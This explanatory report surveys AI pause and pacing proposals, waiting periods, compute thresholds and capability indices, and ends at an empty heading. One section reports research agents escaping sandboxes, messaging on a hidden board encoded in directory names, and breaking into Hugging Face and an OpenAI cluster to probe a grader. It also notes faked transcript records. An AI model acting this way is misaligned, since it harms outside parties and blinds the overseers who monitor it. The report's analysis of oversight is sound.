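# Pre-deployment pauses and third-party verification of AI developers' compliance

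## What a pre-deployment pause is

A pre-deployment pause is a period in which an AI developer may not release a finished model, or may not use it internally, until the developer has met set conditions. Proposals for such pauses concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Only a few companies build these, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The conditions usually concern safety, such as stronger protection against misuse or better evidence that the model behaves as its developer intends. A company that pauses may lose ground to rivals that do not, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has actually paused. Most proposals therefore add a verifier, an organisation independent of the developer that checks whether the developer keeps its commitments or complies with the law.

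### From training to release

A developer first trains a frontier model on a very large body of text and other data. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. During and after training, the developer tests the model, partly to see whether it has reached a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Internal use comes next, with staff running the model for coding, experiments and, increasingly, AI research. The last stage is release, when the developer makes the model available to people outside the company, though some models are never released.

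A halt can fall at any of these points. OpenAI's handling of Astra, one of its upcoming models in the summer of 2026, shows several of them. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model. OpenAI required more testing before any release and stopped internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A significant number of Astra workloads were paused until engineers could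 move them to more secure environments, with priority given to safety research.

Only the limits on Astra's release and internal use count as a pre-deployment pause. The postponed run is a training delay, which puts off the start of training, and the two-week stop interrupted training already under way. The line between these categories is not sharp, because some of Astra's training was still going on when OpenAI restricted its internal use. The model was therefore "finished" only in a loose sense.

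Two broader terms are often confused with these. A moratorium stops all development, or all development above some level of capability, usually for every company at once. Pacing slows the rate at which AI capabilities improve without stopping development, and pausing a particular model is one way to do it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies heavily on this difference in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks safe development is possible. He then asks the field to slow down. His position is consistent if "pausing AI development" means a general stop, but it doesn't specify how large the slowdown should be. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has argued that pacing means taking "enough time"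 to meet reasonable safety bars rather than a fixed delay. Axios, which reported her remark in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), added that the public has no assurance that companies will take that time.

News reports blur the terms further, as the coverage of Anthropic's 30 November 2026 announcement shows. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a delayed release. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay in training. A company that delays only the release can use the new model during the six weeks to build the next one, which it could not do if it had delayed training.

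### The 2023 letter and the companies' own promises

The best-known call for a pause came in March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Laboratories could still have released the models they already had. The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit.

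The letter did not say how anyone would verify the pause, as Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, went a little further. It suggested that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It did not say who would measure the computation or how.

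More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the companies carried on. Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop them, and that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers in 2023 would have had little use for the extra time, because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study. That is a fair point about technical research, but it applies less to the rest of the institute's list, which included new regulators, auditing and liability rules that did not have to wait for stronger models.

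Companies meanwhile wrote conditional pauses into their own safety policies. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had both, and Cohere had neither. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties each kind of restriction to a threshold. If a model reaches "High" capability, OpenAI will not release it until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model under development reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

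Anthropic's promise appeared to go further. It described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But a footnote contained an escape clause, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on course for global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

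In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund report a second reason, that the old rule gave the company an incentive not to admit it had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a halt. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not oblige it to pause. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they preferred the new policy because it was more honest.

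Conditional promises can change what a developer does. OpenAI's slowdown on Astra followed from its own framework, and Axios thought it might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result itself.

### What revived the idea in 2026

One cause was the growing use of AI in AI research. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems build their more capable successors. Amodei dates a sharp acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to this process, which he says has begun across the industry. If he is right, internal use is dangerous in itself, because a model that is never released to customers can still speed up the development of the next one. A pause that covers only release would not prevent this.

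In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They warned of "a real risk" that automated research could push AI capabilities beyond human understanding or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development, which they said the world lacks today. That is a considerable admission from people who run the companies' research. The statement does not call for a pause or commit any signatory to slowing down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

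The other cause was a series of incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked systems outside the companies that ran them. The largest happened at OpenAI in the same month.

### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. To solve an exercise, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a string of text called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a shared internal server, which gave them a way out of the sandboxes.

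OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on a server asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents began using the server as a message board, and some found a route through it to the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders of the later security response did not learn what it meant. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and testing resumed. By 8 July agents had set up a new board, encoding messages in directory names.

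Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. A day later agents were running their own code on the company's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several of its computing clusters.

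The agents broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how the grader worked. They had already found a shortcut for producing the flags, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the grader to reject flags obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how flags were obtained, so the effort could not have raised their scores.

Starting on 13 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. A security alert exposed them on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI connected the two on 20 July and announced its role the next day.

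The most important fact for designing a pause is that the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's technical report calls it an "internal-only research model prototype". A pause on release would not have affected it. The model also had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products. OpenAI did not use its tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning on these tests, and it estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. In later experiments, ChatGPT's ordinary settings reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. Part of the danger therefore came from the looser conditions of internal testing, which a company can tighten without a pause. Amodei, however, worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take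 over much of the internet, and he notes that milder incidents have occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises without pay. OpenAI chose the dates they studied, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the safeguards worked, and what OpenAI planned to do about it. The investigators could not query the main model or collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves. On their first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They received a broader set of 1,196 only on the third visit, and both return visits led them to revise their report substantially.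 OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. These assistants made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that some had lied. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions. The fakes they caught were small and obvious tests, but transcripts are among the main records any verifier would read.

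### Why a promise to pause needs checking

Developers can hide training and internal use more easily than a public release, because customers have to know that a released product exists. OpenAI's agents had been passing forbidden messages for more than two months before the company told the public anything about it, and for most of that time its own security leaders did not know either. A training pause to fix such a problem is no easier to observe. OpenAI itself reported that it had paused training for two weeks, but the investigators' report could not confirm this because their terms excluded remediation.

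The written policies have the same problem. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework", since it sets its safety goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. Amodei now proposes to let outside evaluators work inside each company, which he regards as the key step in making any promise of pacing verifiable.

Competitors need the information as much as the public does. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy still commits the company to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can contain the risk. The policy concedes that Anthropic will often not know enough about its competitors to tell whether either condition is met.

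## What is paused, for how long, and what ends it

To address developers' ignorance of their competitors, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) that when one developer finds a dangerous capability in a model, the others hear of it and pause too. Their scheme, like every later one, must specify what starts the pause, what it forbids, how long it lasts, and who ends it and on what evidence.

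### Coordinated pausing

The scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of these tests, its developer pauses certain research and development activities.
3. Other developers receive notice of the result and pause related activities.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put adequate safety precautions in place.
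5. Developers resume the paused activities only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

A model "fails" here if it shows the dangerous ability, for example by showing that it could guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

The pause has no set length and lasts until the analysis and precautions are complete, which could take a week or several years. This ties its length to the danger, but a company that signs up cannot know how much time it may lose. The scheme also depends heavily on the tests, because a capability that the evaluators miss won't trigger a pause.

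Coordination also weakens a developer's incentive to hide that it has crossed a threshold, an incentive Williams and Freund saw in Anthropic's old policy. A developer loses less by being honest if its rivals have to stop as well. A developer that has fallen behind might even gain by reporting a failure, since the leaders would then have to stop too.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes a developer pause. In the voluntary version, only public pressure does. In the second, developers agree with one another to pause under stated conditions. In the third, a shared auditor tests the models of several developers, who have all agreed to pause if any one model fails. In the fourth, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities. Compared with an agreement alone, a shared auditor makes it harder for a developer to hide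 a bad result and means rivals don't have to show each other their models. Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, especially antitrust law.

OpenAI's handling of Astra resembled the voluntary version without the third step, since no rival had promised to pause in response. Anthropic has asked for something closer to an agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company supported a pause on AI development only if several well-resourced laboratories near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop on the same conditions. Under that rule, a dangerous test result would not be enough on its own to start a pause.

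### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November 2026 essay outlines a US law with five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test the models. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to that of its staff, would check whether its safety practices are adequate and operate as described. A "speed limit" would delay the use of new models in AI research. Finally, the government would control the pace of frontier development by blocking models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

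The plan contains several pauses that end in different ways. The speed limit, which Amodei also calls a waiting period, attracted the most attention. It starts whenever a company has trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", even if the model hasn't failed a test, and it forbids only using that model to improve future frontier models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and he would let a qualified agency increase this substantially. The company could presumably sell the model to customers in the meantime. His wording doesn't limit the ban to the company that trained the model, so it would seem to cover a rival that bought access too.

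The waiting period would end whether or not anyone had shown that the model is safe. If testers found something alarming on day 50, the government would have to use a separate power to block the model. Amodei also wants the government to have this power, which would cover releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. A block would last until the government lifted it, and Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

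The fifth principle works more like Alaga and Schuett's scheme. According to the Associated Press, Amodei would bar companies from training or deploying a model that had crossed a set level of ability unless they had made "corresponding improvements in safety and security". The pause would start when a model crossed that level and end when the company had made the improvements.

Anyone who knows when a 60-day pause started can tell when it ends, and a company can plan around it. But it ends whether or not anyone has learned anything about the model. A company can't simply wait out a pause that lasts until its model passes a safety test, but somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and experts disagree about how to do that. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, accepts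 that contested judgement calls are probably unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. He still supports the government's power to block models, because he trusts the companies' own judgement less. To pace AI development, though, he would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research than make each advance depend on a safety case, which is a developer's argument that its system is safe enough.

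### When the clock starts

A rule that requires a waiting period needs to define when the period begins. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and staff can start using a checkpoint long before the final version exists. If the waiting period begins only when training ends, a company could use a nearly finished checkpoint for research without breaking the rule.

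*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, gives the most detailed answer. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). For a set number of days, the developer could then use that version of the model only for safety testing. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because some problems with more capable models, such as those involving agents that work in swarms or on very long tasks, take longer to appear.

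The rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint in it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly claimed its model was not covered would face a penalty. The rule would also have an exception for emergencies. If a model was already doing damage and the developer had just trained a patched model that could counter it, the auditor could allow early use of that one checkpoint for that purpose only. A standards body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

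Training could continue during the wait. annawang considered blocking it too, but decided against this because developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing if each one stopped their work. Research ideas would also accumulate during the delay, ready to be used all at once when it ended. The drawback of letting training continue is that a stronger checkpoint can replace the one being tested before the tests are finished. That matters less if the stronger checkpoint has to go through its own wait.

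### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI made its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the day of Amodei's essay. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) quotes the two principles: the limits should evolve, and progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

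OpenAI's scheme therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, which would have to stop at each threshold until it had shown enough to justify going further. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a developer continues until a test goes badly. OpenAI's is stricter on paper, particularly for dangers that no existing test can detect.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that OpenAI suggests a common measure of capability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. But OpenAI's Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that did not.

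The proposal's duty to prove safeguards would be a real limit if somebody could reject the proof, so Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, goes too far in calling the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. But OpenAI has not yet named anyone who could reject the proof. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at "a real competitive cost", but it did so because an agent had escaped a training sandbox, not because a model had reached a threshold.

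### What Anthropic did itself

Amodei announced several voluntary steps along with his legislative plan. Three of them hold something back, and the table lists their terms as Constantin (2026) reported them in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

| | Training delay | Release pause | Research wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Anthropic's decision to improve security and alignment first | Anthropic's decision to improve its misuse classifiers first | The end of training for any model that advances the frontier |
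| What it forbids | Pretraining of the next generation of models | General release of new frontier models | Use of the new model in research aimed at improving future models |
| How long it lasts | At least six weeks, from November to January | No fixed period | 14 days |
| What ends it | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | Better classifiers | The calendar |

Pretraining is the first stage of training. Misuse classifiers are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for signs of misuse. The alignment improvements are meant to make the next model behave more as Anthropic intends, and the security work is meant to keep anyone from stealing its weights.

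Amodei said that no safety or security incident caused the training delay, and CyberScoop quotes him as ready to extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". For both the training delay and the release pause, Anthropic sets the standard and decides whether it has met it. Amodei has described some of the work so far. Constantin reports that dozens of technical staff who used to make models more capable now work on making them safer and more secure, and that more than 100 others are following. Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These figures show effort, but an outsider cannot tell from them when the company will be done. The number of issues fixed means little without information on how serious they were and how many remain.

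The research wait needs less judgement. At 14 days, it is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone, a gap that The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes to commercial pressure. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei presented the wait as an experiment, and he has said that it may grow. Parekh adds that safety and security staff may use the new model during the wait. That exception makes sense, since nobody can test a model without running it, but a verifier would have to know both whether staff were using the model and for what purpose. The purpose can be hard to classify, because much of the work of making a model more reliable also makes it more useful. Anthropic also decides which models "advance the frontier", so it could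 in principle avoid the wait by describing a new model as a modest update.

The Straits Times also reports that Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. This and the 14-day wait are the only measures on the list that directly restrict what the company's own staff may do with a model it has already trained.

### Why a pause on release leaves internal use untouched

A release pause stops customers from using a frontier model, but not the developer's own staff. Developers already treat the two groups separately. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists precautions for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale once outsiders have access.

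Anthropic's release pause ends when its misuse classifiers are good enough. Those classifiers are meant to stop misuse, such as a customer getting help writing malware. Anthropic's researchers could still use the model, with the company's approval, to make its successor's training more efficient, because the classifiers are not designed to prevent that. This work could continue throughout the pause, even if it lasted a year.

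It might even go faster, because chips that are not running the new model for the public are free for research, though customers may keep using the older models instead. For this reason, some designs restrict the developer's use of the model rather than the public's. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced in June, suggested that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. Howard does not want to slow AI down himself, but he argues that companies that say they do should accept this rule.

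Howard claims that, by definition, the frontier would not advance under the rule. That does not follow, because rivals could use the leading model to overtake the leader, and the leader could continue with its older models. The rule would narrow the gap between companies, which Howard also values, but it might slow the industry very little.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also considers using public access to slow AI development. One option would require each company to spend a minimum share of its computing power, perhaps 70%, on running models for outside customers, and perhaps another 25% on safety research whose code and results it publishes, which would leave little for building stronger models. The company would have good reason to release models but much less ability to improve them, the reverse of what a release pause does.

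### How much a waiting period slows progress

The details of a hold matter as much as its length. Suppose a developer needs T days to produce each new generation of models, and a rule imposes a hold of h days after each one. If all work stops during the hold, each cycle takes T + h days, so progress slows to T/(T + h) of its previous rate. With T = 120, a 75-day hold, the middle of Amodei's range, slows progress to about 62% of its previous rate.

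But Amodei's rule would not stop all work. Researchers would carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model makes them s times as productive as the old one. In h days the old model does the work that the new one would have done in h/s days, which leaves T − h/s days of work for the new model once the hold ends. The whole cycle then takes

h + (T − h/s) = T + h(1 − 1/s)

days. If s = 1.3, the 75-day hold adds only about 17 days to a 120-day cycle, and progress continues at about 87% of its old rate. A 14-day hold adds about three days and leaves progress at about 97%.

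| Hold after each model (T = 120) | All work stops | Old model continues, s = 1.3 | Old model continues, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 90% | 97% | 94% |
| 60 days | 67% | 90% | 80% |
| 75 days | 62% | 87% | 76% |
| 90 days | 57% | 85% | 73% |

These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that without the hold every generation would take 120 days, which requires each one to be harder to build than the last by just enough to cancel the gain from better models. They assume that s is the same for every generation and applies to all of the work, but some of the time goes on training runs, which a better research assistant does not shorten much. The calculation also assumes that the developer obeys the rule, cannot use early checkpoints, and does not save up ideas to try when the hold ends.

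The value of s matters most, and nobody has measured it directly. METR has estimated that Anthropic's AI progress is now about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI speeds progress up by a factor of 1.7. That factor includes everything AI now contributes to the company's research. The gain from one model to the next should usually be smaller, so 1.3 is a reasonable guess for s, but an unusually large leap in a single model could make it much higher. A waiting period would set the developer back most in that case, which is a point in favour of having one.

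The hold also has more effect when cycles are short. If AI researchers cut the time for a generation from 120 days to 30, the same 14-day hold would slow progress to about 90% of its rate without a hold, instead of 97%. With a 75-day hold the formula breaks down, because the old model would finish the next generation in 39 days, before the hold on the current one had ended. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps a chain reaction from running away. On these assumptions the comparison is apt, because the rule has little effect at today's pace and more as the pace quickens.

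More elaborate models take that acceleration into account. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the rule to the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might automate its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Gould and Bostock say the delays are this short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The simple formula would suggest the same reason.

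For earlier milestones, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait applied throughout, he estimates delays of about two weeks and four weeks. The two sets of results are similar, but they come from one group's modelling and so do not confirm each other. Lifland calls his assumptions about the 60-to-90-day wait generous and the uncertainty high.

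In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström makes a rougher estimate, which is useful as an upper bound. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, and that no progress happens during each 14-day wait. The six waits then gain 84 days in total. If work continues with the old model and s = 1.3, they gain about 19 days. Häggström considers even 84 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do.

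Because Anthropic's other research would continue during the six-week training delay, Lifland estimates that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two judgements are compatible, because a company that postpones a new generation of models by six weeks can lose customers and prestige without much slowing the research that leads to the next generation. The delay may still be well worth having because it gives more time for security work.

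### Longer waits and wider limits

In September Amodei argued that an extra "year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period would provide far less time than that. This is a fair criticism of the 60 to 90 days but a weaker one of the whole plan, since an agency could lengthen the waiting period and the threshold rule has no time limit. If the delay in reaching critical capabilities grew in proportion to the waiting period, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of about six months. The period would probably have to be longer, because in their results each extra day of waiting adds less delay than the one before.

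Lifland and colleagues had already suggested a delay of about that length in August. Under one of their four options, companies couldn't use a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training finished. This would slow research and also delay when a model could sabotage that research or shape its successor to share its own goals. As with the shorter waits, an auditor would have to be able to tell when staff were using a model for AI research, but over a much longer period.

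Their simplest option is a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier capabilities, including those of models that never leave the company. During the halt, companies might have to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. It would end when the government had better rules ready. The most ambitious option has no fixed trigger or length. The government would set a ceiling on risk, for instance less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and independent assessors would judge whether each company stayed below it, though an estimate of such a small risk would be uncertain and easy to dispute. Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal arrangement if officials and assessors do it well, but less robust than the other options if they are incompetent or malicious.

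Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, prefer a limit that applies all the time. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, an independent auditor would verify the figures, and research to make models more capable could take no more than a fixed share. They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by about a year. That is roughly three times the delay Gould and Bostock get from a 60-day wait, although the two delays have different end points. The cap causes a longer delay because a company has no substitute for the computing power it gives up, whereas during a waiting period the old model can do most of the new one's work. Larsen and Dean also belong to the AI Futures Project, so their estimate shares much of its background with the others. They think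 a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to establish a more lasting policy.

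## Which models are covered and how progress is measured

All of these designs require someone to judge whether a new model is capable enough to start a waiting period or cross a threshold, and a government that wants to slow AI progress has to know how fast AI is advancing. A verifier can't enforce a limit on something it can't measure, and if the measure is poor, the rule will hold back the wrong models even when every company obeys it.

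### Training compute

Laws usually define frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Compute is a practical criterion because a developer can estimate it before training starts, nobody has to agree on a set of test questions, and a model's behavior can't distort the measurement. But a compute threshold identifies the most capable models only if capability rises roughly in line with compute.

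That link is weakening. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread on LessWrong. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, adds that Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run passing 10^26 operations.

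Vladimir Nesov, replying in backslashN's thread, pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. If so, the legal threshold covers the very top models for now, but not those just behind them.

A fixed compute threshold will miss more models as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a sixth. At that rate, a dangerous ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the threshold to be cut tenfold, to 10^25, which would offset only about 15 months of progress.

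Another gap is computation that happens after training, which doesn't count towards a training total. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early that lawmakers were assuming stronger AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model computes for longer before it answers.

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it. A company's total research compute may therefore remain a good sign of whether it is at the frontier, even when the size of a single training run is not. This is a reason to prefer rules like Larsen and Dean's cap on research computing to rules that apply to individual training runs.

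### Capability indices

The alternative is to test what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, but a single benchmark covers a narrow range of skills and soon becomes too easy. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI built on the method of Ho and colleagues. The method assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

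expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Each benchmark has its own value of a, which sets how steeply scores rise as ability increases. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Two models can then be compared even if they have never been tested on the same benchmark, provided other models and benchmarks link them.

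Suppose a benchmark has D = 2 and a = 3, and a series of models starts with an ability of 1.4 that grows by 0.6 a year. That growth rate is the average Epoch AI found among state-of-the-art models on its original scale.

| Year | Ability C | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 14% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.6 | 86% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 97% |

Ability grows by the same amount every year, but the score rises by 36 points in each of the first two years and by only 11 in the last. The index corrects for this by inferring ability from the score.

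Anthropic uses its own version, the AECI, which has a different numerical scale. It draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and the online notes *Epoch AI* warn that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. On the AECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, Anthropic's strongest released model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4, and an unreleased model from November scores 186.3. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, but 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so a regulator could not safely treat a three-point gap between the companies as real.

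A verifier would also need to know how uncertain each score is. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, by Barry, explains that Epoch AI changed its index to a Bayesian model partly for this reason. The scale itself is a harder problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do. A ceiling would still work without equal units, since it only requires that stronger models score higher, but a speed limit of, say, ten points a year would not, because ten points might be a small step at one level and a huge one at another. Even whether progress appears to have sped up can depend on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

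### OpenAI's loss limit and Anthropic's reply

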